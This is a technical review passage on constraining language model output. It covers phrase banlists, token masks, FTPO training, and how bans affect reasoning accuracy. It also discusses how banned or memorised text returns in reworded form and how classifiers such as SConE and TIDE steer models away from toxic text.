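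The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO. The researchers trained both methods until 85% of the chosen tokens beat the rejected ones, although they found that DPO starts to do serious damage at about 40%. In a separate test with 1,000 entries, they raised β to 1, which keeps the model closer to the original. DPO then lost less than 1% in quality but removed only 74.7% of the phrases, compared with 94.4% for FTPO. FTPO still did better, but the large quality gap in the main table is partly due to training DPO well past the 40% point.

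Results also vary between models. With 1,000 entries, FTPO removed 89% of the phrases from Mistral-Small's output, and the model's score improved slightly. FTPO removed only 66% from Llama-3.3-70B's output. Training several layers made Llama repeat itself in long stories, so the researchers trained only its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into logits. Anyone who uses FTPO on a new model should therefore test it on long outputs, where repetition is most likely to show.

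Even the best of these models still wrote about one-thirteenth as many banned phrases as it would have without the training. An operator who needs a hard ban could run the Antislop sampler on the trained model. With a banlist of 8,000 entries, FTPO would leave the sampler only about a sixth as many phrases to delete, which should recover much of the lost speed. But the training fixes the banlist in the weights, so it best suits stock phrases that the operator expects to ban for as long as the model is in use.

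## Measuring what a ban does to output quality

Paech and colleagues compared the output quality of backtracking and token banning but didn't test masks. Most research on how masks affect quality concerns format constraints. Early researchers warned that these constraints make models reason worse. Later researchers ran experiments and attributed most of the decline to the prompt, but their results are only partly reassuring about bans.

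### The dispute over constrained decoding

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models' answers to the same questions in free text and in formats such as JSON. On reasoning tasks, accuracy fell under format restrictions, and usually fell further when the restrictions were stricter. On classification tasks, where the answer comes from a fixed list, accuracy in JSON was often as high as in free text or higher.

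Some of the losses had little to do with masking. On a task that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo in OpenAI's JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it answered before reasoning. In a test that varied only the prompt, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, Claude 3 Haiku scored 87% when the prompt only asked for JSON and 23% when it also prescribed the fields.

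Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the two causes by running the same prompts with and without a mask. These are the averages for six open models on reasoning tests:

| Setting | Accuracy | Replies in a valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | not applicable |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Same request, plus a mask | 55.7% | 92.2% |

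Asking for a format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of these three, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points of accuracy on competition mathematics when a mask enforced an XML grammar, compared with under 3 points when the prompt alone asked for XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON and little else. A mask that does little harm on average can still ruin a particular model's output.

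*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Matched prompts

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough defence of masking. They used ten open models to solve problems and an eleventh to extract answers from free text. When they kept the prompt and expected format the same with and without the mask, constrained output did as well as unconstrained output or better, with gains of up to 17.4 percentage points.

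They distinguish format constraints, such as valid JSON, from validity constraints, which exclude answers that can't be right. In the last-letter task with four names, the answer must have exactly four letters. These are the accuracies when the models reasoned freely and the mask applied only to the final answer:

| Model | No mask | Format only | Format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
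| Gemma2-9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the four-letter rule. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". The mask didn't let it stop after three letters, and it wrote "oyaa".

Other large gains come from how answers are graded. When Gemma2-9B had to write both its reasoning and its answer to GSM8K problems in JSON, it scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. Almost none of its replies without the mask were valid JSON, and the test counted invalid replies as wrong, though a person might have found many correct answers in them.

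The choice of format still matters. With the mask on, Llama3-8B scored 71.8% on GSM8K when it reasoned inside JSON and 77.8% when it reasoned freely and then wrote the answer in JSON. Earlier in the year, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed reasoning freely first in *Thinking Before Constraining*, because constraints imposed too early could restrict reasoning. After later experiments, they attributed the loss to the prompt and the format rather than the mask, but the practical advice is still to let the model reason before constraining its answer.

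### Why the defence doesn't cover bans

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a mask can't make a correct answer less likely if that answer satisfies the constraint. Their proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed and uses the fact, explained earlier, that masking never lowers the probability of a permitted text. A well-designed JSON format meets the condition because its answer field can hold any text, but a ban doesn't meet it when the correct answer requires a banned word.

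Suppose "Elara" is on the banlist and a user asks which moon of Jupiter Charles Perrine discovered in January 1905. The correct answer is Elara. If the model gives "Elara" a probability of 0.9 and "Himalia", a moon he had found a month earlier, 0.08, the mask raises "Himalia" to 0.8. The user gets a wrong answer, worded as confidently as the right one would have been.

Most requests have many acceptable answers, so a ban removes some good texts and some bad ones. Let *g* be the share of all answers that are good, *b* the share that contain the banned phrase, and *g<sub>b</sub>* the share that are good and contain it. Under exact conditioning, the share of good answers becomes

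$$g_{\text{new}} = \frac{g - g_b}{1 - b}$$

A ban raises the share of good answers above *g* only if answers with the phrase are worse than average. Suppose 80% of all answers are good and 10% contain the phrase. A ban raises the share of good answers to 83% if 50% of the answers with the phrase are good, but lowers it to 79% if 90% of them are. A mask can shift the share further because it also distorts the relative probabilities of the remaining answers.

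Nguyen and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes close to a ban on the right word. They asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Critical":

| Model | No mask | Substitutes only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | 85.8% |

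Most answers were still right, which the researchers consider promising for content filtering, but the error rates of both 4B models more than doubled. The researchers still prompted the models for the forbidden labels, and listing the substitutes in the prompt would probably have prevented some of the errors. An operator who bans a word that some tasks need should also tell the model what to write instead.

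### Banning "wait" during reasoning

The proof doesn't cover bans that act during reasoning either, because these bans change the steps that lead to the answer. The closest evidence comes from attempts to shorten the reasoning of models that keep rechecking their work. These models often begin a check with "Wait" or "Hmm", so several teams have tried banning such words.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned a list that also included common words such as "but", "now" and "any". They searched each model's vocabulary for every token that contained a listed word, then removed false matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh". AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and EMMA-mini tests reasoning about images:

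| Model | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | −14% |
| QvQ-72B | EMMA-mini | 32.0% | 28.0% | −26% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | EMMA-mini | 34.8% | 27.5% | −60% |

The small gains mean little because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. With five runs of each, QwQ-32B's improvement amounts to two more correct answers out of 150. The losses on images are larger. Smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, lost more than 12 points on AIME 2025.

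Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, penalised a similar list in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 mathematics problems, answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter and accuracy hardly changed. They also found that inserting one "wait" made the word about 100 times as likely over the next 20 positions, so banning it also prevents the further checks it tends to set off.

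Many of those checks seem unnecessary. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models and found that their checks mostly confirmed the first answer and rarely corrected it.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, reached the opposite conclusion. They looked for the points in a model's reasoning where its internal state carried the most information about the correct answer, and found words like "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore" there. Banning these words clearly lowered accuracy in mathematics, while banning the same number of other tokens at random had little effect. The choice of words may explain part of the disagreement, since "so" and "therefore" introduce conclusions as well as second thoughts. The type of model can't explain all of it, because the model Ding and colleagues tested had also learned from a larger one.

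Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, provide the most useful comparison for anyone banning ordinary vocabulary. They tested a ban on reflection words in the prompt, the same ban as a mask, and a mask on 35 everyday words such as "first", "left", "total" and "value". These are the percentages of correct first answers for two sizes of a DeepSeek model:

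| Size and test | No ban | Reflection words, prompt | Reflection words, mask | Everyday words, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 25.7 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
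| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 88.8 |

Masking the everyday words lowered accuracy in six of the eight rows, usually by 1.5 to 4 points, while masking the reflection words lowered it in only three. However, the researchers cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens, which is short for such models. A ban that shortens the reasoning lets more answers finish within the limit, so part of the benefit may disappear with a higher limit.

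All of these experiments used open models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. They show that a reasoning model can often do without particular words, but that the effect on output quality depends on the model, the task and the list of banned phrases. Unless the ban must cover the hidden reasoning, it is safer to exempt that reasoning.

### Asking in the prompt instead

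Asking a model in the prompt to avoid a word leaves it free to use the word where the text needs it, but the request can fail or make the word more likely. Yu and colleagues instructed models in the prompt to avoid a list of words that included "wait", and in some settings the models then wrote "wait" more often than before.

People told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one, an effect psychologists call ironic rebound. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found a similar effect in language models. It appeared immediately after an instruction not to mention something and grew stronger when more text followed, especially meaningful text. Repetition helped to suppress the word. An operator with a long system prompt could therefore try placing the word list near the end, or repeating it there.

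The evidence for a full rebound is mixed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how well a concept could be recovered from a model's internal state. The concept was much easier to recover when the prompt told the model to avoid it than when the prompt never mentioned it, but harder to recover than after an ordinary mention.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model wrote a word despite an instruction to avoid it. In 39.9% of these failures, the instruction had lowered the word's probability, but not enough. In 32.9% it had made little difference, and in 27.2% it had made the word more likely. Because these are shares of the failures, instructions backfire in far fewer than 27.2% of all cases. The paper suggests describing a category, such as "Do not mention any cities" instead of "Do not say Paris". That works when the whole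 category is unwanted, but someone who wants to stop a model from overusing "crucial" has no such category to name.

Newer models may be better at following instructions to avoid certain words, though they sometimes follow them too literally. Schmalbach gave GPT-5.6 Sol a list of 93 words to avoid while editing five articles. Those words appeared once in the edited articles, compared with 11 times in five articles edited without the list. But two of the articles edited with the list lost or changed information, while all five edited without it kept their meaning.

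The sample is too small to prove that the list caused the damage. If the list had no effect, both of the damaged articles, out of ten in total, would fall in the group with the list about 22% of the time. Even so, the list wasn't worth the risk, because the model used the listed words only about twice per article without it. Schmalbach's test of a token bias used a different model and different articles, so comparing the two results doesn't show which method is safer.

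### How to test a ban

The basic test is to run the same prompts with and without the ban, using the same model, settings and random seeds. The prompts should resemble real requests. With matching seeds, the two answers usually stay identical until the ban first changes which token is chosen, which makes it easy to find the passages it affected. Hosted models may not give repeatable output, in which case a second run without the ban shows how much the answers vary without it.

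Two counts come first: how often the banned patterns still appear, and how often close variants do, such as other inflections, hyphenated forms and misspellings. It also helps to look for words that have become more common. This function lists them:

```python
import re
from collections import Counter

def risen(without_ban, with_ban, minimum=20):
    def count(texts):
        return Counter(re.findall(r"\w+", " ".join(texts).lower()))
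    a, b = count(without_ban), count(with_ban)
    size_a, size_b = sum(a.values()), sum(b.values())
    ratio = {w: (b[w] / size_b) / ((a[w] + 1) / size_a)
             for w in b if b[w] >= minimum}
    return sorted(ratio, key=ratio.get, reverse=True)[:50]
```

If banning "Elara" puts "Lyra" at the top of this list, the model has swapped one stock name for another. The ban has also reduced diversity if "Lyra" now appears where many different names used to. Counting the distinct names, openings and phrases across all the answers will show this loss, which someone reading the answers one by one may miss.

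Repetition within an answer is easy to measure as the share of five-word sequences that occur more than once. The ban should not raise this share or the share of answers that reach the length limit. A spelling and grammar checker finds the crudest errors. A person should then read the sentences where the answers with and without the ban first differ, since awkward substitutions are most likely there.

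Checking facts takes more work. For edited or summarised text, the reader should compare names, numbers, dates and qualifications with the source, and count a missing "appears" or "may" as an error. For questions with known answers, a program can mark the answers, but it must accept different wordings. Lee and colleagues found that text matching missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup, which exaggerated the harm. A program that looks for the word "Positive" would likewise miss correct answers from a model banned from writing that word.

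Average accuracy can also hide changes in both directions. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, format requests with a mask turned 25.9% of the answers that were right in free text into wrong ones, although average accuracy fell by only about 6 points. Other answers had changed from wrong to right. It is therefore better to count the questions that changed. If the ban spoils *l* answers and fixes *f*, a simple test of the difference is

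$$z = \frac{l - f}{\sqrt{l + f}}$$

A *z* above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If a ban spoils 30 of 1,000 answers and fixes 15, *z* is 2.2, even though accuracy falls by only 1.5 points.

Perplexity is a poor substitute for these checks, because a few bad tokens barely change the average. Suppose a 1,000-token article has a perplexity of 14.5, and the ban replaces one typical token with one that has a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token could make a sentence ungrammatical, but perplexity would rise only to 14.6. A false statement can be as predictable as a true one, and repetitive text is very predictable. A successful ban on clichés may even raise perplexity, because clichés are easy to predict.

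A model acting as judge will notice loops and broken spelling, as GPT-5 did in the tests by Paech and colleagues. But a judge that sees only the finished text can't tell that a qualification has disappeared or that a name has changed, so it helps to include the source. A judge may also score answers higher for containing the phrases that the ban is meant to remove. To find out how much a judge misses, an operator can take 50 good answers, change one fact or remove one qualification in each, and count how many of the errors the judge reports.

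Human readers should compare pairs of answers in random order, without knowing which answer was produced under the ban. At least two people should read each pair, since Zamaraeva's two readers mostly disagreed about which uses of "rather than" were annoying. If there were no real difference, answers produced under the ban would win between 40 and 60 of 100 comparisons about 95% of the time, so only a result outside that range is much evidence of a difference. Measuring serious errors takes a larger sample, because even if none of 100 answers contains one, the true rate could still be about 3%.

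The test also needs prompts that require a banned word, such as questions to which it is the answer, requests to quote or explain it, and requests involving names that contain it. Harder cases can be modelled on the game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using a list of related ones. *Don't Say It!* (2026) uses the game to compare bans in the prompt, in the sampler and inside the model. Results for prompts that require a banned word should be reported separately, because an overall average can hide them. If 1% of requests need a banned word and the ban spoils 90% of those answers, overall accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points, which a test on a few hundred ordinary prompts would probably miss.

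## How banned content returns in other words

A mask, a backtracking sampler and a word filter all compare text with a list of strings without checking what the text means, so a model that can't use one wording can still express the same thing in another. Researchers have also used bans deliberately to make models reword things.

### Using bans to produce paraphrases

Hu, Rudinger and colleagues (2019), in *PARABANK*, banned words to make a translation system write paraphrases. They started with Czech sentences that already had English translations. For each one, they picked words from the English version and had the system translate the Czech again without them:

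| Existing translation | Banned words | New translation |
|---|---|---|
| How often do earthquakes occur? | occur | How often are earthquakes happening? |
| How often do earthquakes occur? | occur, often | What frequency do earthquakes happen? |
| This myth involves three misconceptions. | misconceptions | This myth has three false ideas. |
| It didn't mean anything, okay? | okay, mean, means, meaning, meant | It was nothing, all right? |

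The last row also bans the inflected forms of "mean". The researchers banned inflected forms in some runs because the system could otherwise have produced a trivial paraphrase by changing only a word's ending.

At least three people rated each new sentence from 0 to 100 for how close it was in meaning to the existing translation. They also flagged sentences that were ungrammatical or made no sense. The researchers measured shared wording with BLEU, a score based on how many words and short word sequences two texts have in common, here on a scale of 0 to 100:

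| Words banned per sentence | Similarity in meaning | Grammatical and meaningful | Shared wording (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.6 | 82% | 34.1 |
| one | 76.1 | 77% | 26.9 |
| three | 66.7 | 66% | 14.7 |

Banning three words cut the shared wording by more than half but lowered the similarity in meaning by only about a sixth. The banned words in this table were fairly common and included prepositions. In a similar run, the system had to translate "I told her I was proud to work for them" without using "to" or "for", and it wrote "I told her I was really proud of working with them."

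A model writing a story can avoid a banned phrase by changing the content. If "Elara" is on the banlist, for example, the story can leave out that character. A translation system can't do this, because it has to convey what the source sentence says. A chatbot answering a question is closer to the translation system, because the question determines much of what a useful answer has to contain.

### The same word in another form

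When a word is banned, the easiest substitute is often another form of the same word. English words have few forms, but a Czech noun can have about ten. *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this substitution happens in English-to-Czech translation.

The system first translated English news sentences without a ban. Every word in its translation that didn't appear in a human translation of the same sentence was then banned, and the system tried again. It received the banned words along with the English sentence. It had learned from training examples to avoid words listed this way, but no mask prevented it from using them.

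In the second attempt, 9% of the banned words came back in the same form and another 25% in a different form. The researchers then trained a version that received only the stems of the banned words, in the hope that it would learn to avoid all their forms:

| Banned words given as | Same form | Different form | Total returned | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full words | 9% | 25% | 34% | 38.5 |
| stems | 22% | 17% | 39% | 36.9 |

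Fewer banned words returned in a different form, but more than twice as many returned unchanged, so the total went up. The translations also got slightly worse. The BLEU score was 30.9 without any ban and rose with the ban because the list identified which of the system's words the human translator hadn't used. The totals are slightly imprecise because the software that matched different forms of a word sometimes made mistakes. Even with no ban, it found only 96% of the words present.

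A mask would have blocked nearly all of the 9%, but it would not have reduced the 25% and might have increased it. The study doesn't report different forms for its mask-like methods. With a mask, an operator can at least list every form or write a pattern that covers them.

Banned words also came back in other ways. In one sentence, "diskusi" returned as "diskuzi", an alternative spelling. In another, the system repeated a banned word but put a quotation mark in front of it, which changed how the tokenizer split the word. The system also kept some words that have no good substitute, such as "Assam", an Indian state, and the Czech for "two-thirds" in a sentence about a two-thirds majority in Congress.

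A broad enough ban does remove content, but it also makes the text worse. In another experiment, Jon and colleagues banned nearly every content word of the first translation. Their strictest filter let only 9% of those words through. The BLEU score, which they calculated against up to 1,000 human translations of each sentence, fell from 46.5 to 8.7.

### Blocking copied passages with a Bloom filter

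The most thorough test of a string ban concerns passages a model has memorised from its training data. Ippolito and colleagues built a mask called MemFree, which blocks any token that would complete a 10-token sequence found in the training data. They used it to study filters like the one in GitHub's Copilot, whose exact workings are not public.

MemFree was tested on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Searching that much text at every step would be too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set.

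A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a sequence, the program calculates its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the sequence is not in the set. If all of them are 1, the sequence is probably in the set, but other entries may have set the same bits by chance.

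For a false alarm rate *p*, the number of bits per entry is

$$\frac{m}{N} = \frac{-\ln p}{(\ln 2)^2}$$

where *m* is the length of the row and *N* is the number of entries. With the 1% rate that the researchers chose, this comes to 9.6 bits and 7 hash functions. Storing the ten token numbers themselves would take 160 bits. Even so, a filter with every 10-token sequence in the Pile would take 40.5 gigabytes. The researchers included only sequences that occur at least ten times, since models mostly memorise repeated text. This reduced the filter to 1.6 gigabytes, enough for about 1.3 billion sequences. One processor core can do 10,000 lookups in 50 milliseconds.

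The researchers gave the models the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and had them write the next 50 with greedy decoding. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 passages word for word without a ban, but only 4 with MemFree. Those four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the filter didn't include them.

### Copies with small changes

The text that replaced these copies was often almost the same. Ippolito and colleagues list many of the changes that got past the filter:

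| Blocked | Written instead |
|---|---|
| Wildlife | Wildife |
| claim | claims |
| Quarter | quarter |
| said, replied | answered |
| sections, parts, main | categories |

Other copies differed only in punctuation or spacing. No one had told the models to disguise the text. The mask removed the most probable token, and the next most probable one was often a misspelling or a synonym. After that token, the memorised passage was again the most likely continuation.

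A model can easily reproduce most of a passage despite a ban on copying ten-token sequences. If it changes every tenth token, every sequence of ten includes a changed token, so the ban never applies. In a 50-token passage, five changes are enough, and the other 45 tokens stay the same.

BLEU gives such a copy a high score. It combines the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and groups of four. If each token counts as a word, those shares are 0.90, 0.82, 0.73 and 0.64 here, and their geometric mean is 0.76 on a scale of 0 to 1. Ippolito and colleagues count anything above 0.75 as a near copy. With MemFree, the average score was about 0.6 for models of all sizes, but that average includes passages the model had never memorised. Many of the closest copies, with scores above 0.9, were repetitive text or lists of numbers.

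The prompts came straight from the training data, and some of the passages occurred there more than 100 times, so this was a severe test. Ordinary conversation would trigger such copying much less often. But Copilot made similar changes in 2022 with its own filter switched on. Given the beginning of a widely copied text, it sometimes continued with different capitalization, small errors or altered spacing.

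The filter also blocked text that nobody would call copied, such as "Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974", a law's name that is long enough and common enough to be on the list. In a collection about US legislation, 89% of the reference summaries contained at least one blocked sequence. In a set of Russian texts, 99.6% did, and 43% of all their 10-token sequences were blocked. GPT-Neo's tokenizer was built for English and splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens may cover only a couple of words. These figures are a worst case, because a model can usually write a good summary without matching the reference exactly. At a rate of 1%, false alarms would also change about ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer unnecessarily, though the researchers saw no effect on quality.

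### What later research adds

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely near copies are without a ban. Given part of *The Great Gatsby*, the open model Llama 1 13B continued with the novel's exact words 14.3% of the time. One near copy was slightly more likely, at 14.8%, and another had a probability of 6.7%. If a ban removed only the exact continuation and rescaled the other probabilities, the combined probability of the two near copies would rise from 21% to 25%.

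Near copying also happens with Wikipedia text, not just famous novels. OLMo 2 32B, another open model, would reproduce 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages tested exactly at least once in 1,000 attempts, and 2.57% when near copies are included. Some passages came out as near copies more than 85% of the time but never exactly, so a check for exact matches would have rated them as perfectly safe.

Adding near copies to the banlist doesn't work because there are too many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most two tokens. A program could instead measure how similar the output is to each protected passage and block anything above a threshold. It could also ignore capitals, punctuation and spacing when comparing texts. That would catch "quarter" for "Quarter", but not a misspelling such as "Wildife" or a changed word such as "answered".

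A similarity threshold also causes false alarms, especially for code, where many people write nearly the same thing. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gave a model the beginnings of Python functions from its training data, and 1.6% of its completions nearly matched the originals. For a comparison model that wasn't trained on those functions, the rate was still 1.2%. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish a copied function from one the model produced independently.

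The training data may also lack the passage that needs blocking. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a finding by Liu and colleagues that models can complete some texts word for word without having seen them in that exact form. A filter built from the training data, like MemFree's, would not contain those passages. Building one also requires access to that data, as *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) points out, and most companies that use a model don't have it.

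*Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested MemFree and three other approaches on news articles and books that a rights holder might want blocked, and none was best on every measure. MemFree and an instruction in the prompt each reduced copying but did not stop it. Training the model to forget the texts also reduced copying, but it destroyed much of the model's knowledge of the facts in them. The fourth approach runs the model a second time with the protected text in its context and subtracts part of the resulting logits. This worked well against copying, but it was slow and risked making the answers less useful.

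For copyrighted text, it is partly an advantage that a string ban blocks only specific wording. Copyright protects the wording of a news article but not the facts it reports, so Wei and colleagues want a model to remain able to state those facts. *Obliviate* (2025) pursues a similar goal by changing the model itself so that it stops reproducing passages but keeps their meaning. Blocking only the wording doesn't help when the content is the problem, as with a home address, which is just as private in a different sentence.

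Preventing a model from memorising text during training avoids the need to filter out variants of that text later. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with measures against memorisation. Given passages from the training data, the models produced continuations that overlapped with the originals no more than unrelated books do, however often the models had seen the passages. Only those who train the model can use this approach.

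*Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overrated copying as a privacy threat, particularly for text that appeared fewer than four times during a model's training. MemFree's results are compatible with this, since its filter covered only text that occurs at least ten times. Widely copied text, such as song lyrics and software licences, is therefore a bigger concern for an operator than a document that appeared online once.

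### Whether anyone wants the banned content

How much protection a string ban gives depends on who or what is trying to get around it. A ban works well against clichés in a storytelling app, because most users don't want to read about Elara or hearts hammering against ribs. If a cliché comes back in a milder form, the worst result is a dull sentence, and the operator can add the new wording to the list.

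Memorised text is harder to block, even when the user wants nothing forbidden. The model already gives a near copy high probability, and banning the exact copy raises that probability further. A competitor's name can return in a similar way. If a phone maker bans "Apple", its chatbot may write "the maker of the iPhone" when it has to mention the company. Counting exact matches misses both cases, so an operator who protects particular passages should also measure how similar the output is to them.

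A string ban is not a security measure against a user who wants the content. The operator has to list the forbidden strings in advance, and the user can keep trying until the model produces a wording that isn't on the list. The model is good at rewording, which is one of its main uses. Ippolito and colleagues consider it impossible to anticipate every style in which a model could reproduce a text, and expect the task to get harder as models improve. They therefore call exact-match defences necessary but not sufficient, and warn in their title of a false sense of privacy.

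Stopping such a user requires controls that don't depend on wording. If a chatbot must not reveal customer records, the safest course is to keep them out of its training data and prompt, and give it access only to what the current user may see. A string ban can still stop accidental disclosures, and repeated matches in the logs may mean that someone is trying to extract the records. But the records may have leaked in other words even if the logs show few matches.

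### Steering by a classifier

The obvious response is to ban the meaning instead of the words. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) does this with SConE, a method that steers a model using a classifier, which scores text for a property such as toxicity. Kareem Ahmed also led the work on Gen-C, the method from an earlier section that samples under a list of banned words.

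SConE uses the ideal correction described earlier, which multiplies each candidate token's probability by the chance that the finished text will be acceptable. The classifier now decides what is acceptable, so no finite-state machine can help with the calculation. Scoring every possible continuation is out of the question. SConE works like this at each step:

1. It takes the most probable candidates for the next token.
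2. For each candidate, a smaller language model quickly drafts the rest of the text.
3. The classifier scores the draft.
4. SConE estimates the average score of similar texts, multiplies the candidate's probability by it, and rescales.

The estimate in the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(y)] \approx \phi(s) + \nabla\phi(s) \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}[e(y)] - e(s)\big)$$

where *s* is the draft, φ(*s*) is the classifier's probability that it is acceptable, and *e*(*s*) is the average of the vectors that represent its tokens inside the classifier. The gradient ∇φ(*s*) describes how the score changes when that average changes slightly. The average of *e*(*y*) over texts similar to the draft is easy to compute, so SConE needs to run the classifier only once per draft.

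The researchers tested SConE with Llama 3.2 1B on 400 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic. The model continued each prompt ten times with up to 25 tokens. These are the shares of prompts for which at least one of the ten continuations was toxic:

| Method | Nontoxic prompts | Toxic prompts | All prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 10.0% | 64.5% | 37.25% | 12.2 |
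| Best of several drafts | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.75% | 15.5 |
| SConE | 0.5% | 0% | 0.25% | 14.9 |

With SConE, only one prompt out of 400 produced toxic continuations, compared with 149 without control. With a list of banned words, more than a quarter of the toxic prompts in Gen-C still produced a toxic completion, though that test used different prompts, a different model and a different scorer.

Much of the improvement is possible without SConE. Generating several complete drafts and keeping the one the classifier rated best reduced the number of prompts with a toxic continuation to 11. That takes a few lines of code and works with any model. Both methods raised perplexity by about a quarter, which may mean the text was less fluent, though replacing a predictable insult would also raise perplexity.

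The largest weakness of the test is that the same classifier steered the model and judged the results. If the classifier misses some kind of insult, SConE won't steer the model away from it, and the evaluation won't count it. The 0.25% therefore includes only toxic text that the classifier detected, and human readers might find more.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) used a second classifier to check TIDE, the method they propose in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. TIDE makes small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, rather than to the sampler, until Perspective API scores the output's toxicity below 0.5. On 1,199 difficult prompts, this lowered the share with a toxic completion from 63.9% to 0.3% for GPT-2 Large, while perplexity rose from 4.1 to 5.5. When the second classifier judged the results, TIDE still produced less toxic text than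 competing methods at a similar perplexity. Two classifiers can miss the same toxic text, but this is better evidence than a score from the classifier that guided the changes. TIDE took up to 9 seconds per answer, compared with about 1 second for a faster competing method.

People can also misuse output constraints, because software that steers a model away from harmful text can generally steer it the other way.

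### What a classifier can't guarantee

A correct mask keeps a banned string such as "rich tapestry" out of the output for any prompt and any model, and anyone can check this by searching the text. A classifier can't guarantee the same for a banned meaning. A filter can block all text with a toxicity score above 0.5, but some toxic text may score lower and still reach the reader. SConE only makes high-scoring text less likely, so it doesn't guarantee a limit on the score either.

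The score can often fail to reflect the meaning. According to Saglam and Kalogerias, using a threshold of 0.5 matches human raters' judgments 88% of the time. Errors are a bigger problem when the banned content is rare. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are toxic, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 answers, it misses 10 toxic ones and blocks 585, of which 495 are harmless. As with word lists, the errors may mostly affect particular dialects or subjects.

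A classifier can have a higher error rate on steered text than on the ordinary text used to test it. A filter scores only what the model happened to write, whereas SConE and TIDE search for text that scores well. Some of that text will score well because the classifier is wrong about it.

The standard can also change without notice. Perspective API changes over time, so Saglam and Kalogerias had to rescore all the competing methods before comparing them. A company that relies on an outside scorer may block an answer in June that it allowed in March. A list of strings stays the same until someone edits it, and the operator can tell a user exactly which entry blocked an answer.

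An operator can use a mask to block the few words that must never appear and a classifier to reduce unwanted meaning in everything else. Ahmed and colleagues note that SConE works together with methods that enforce rules about strings. The hard guarantee still covers only the strings. Only human readers can establish how well the classifier works, by reading a random sample of the answers it let through.
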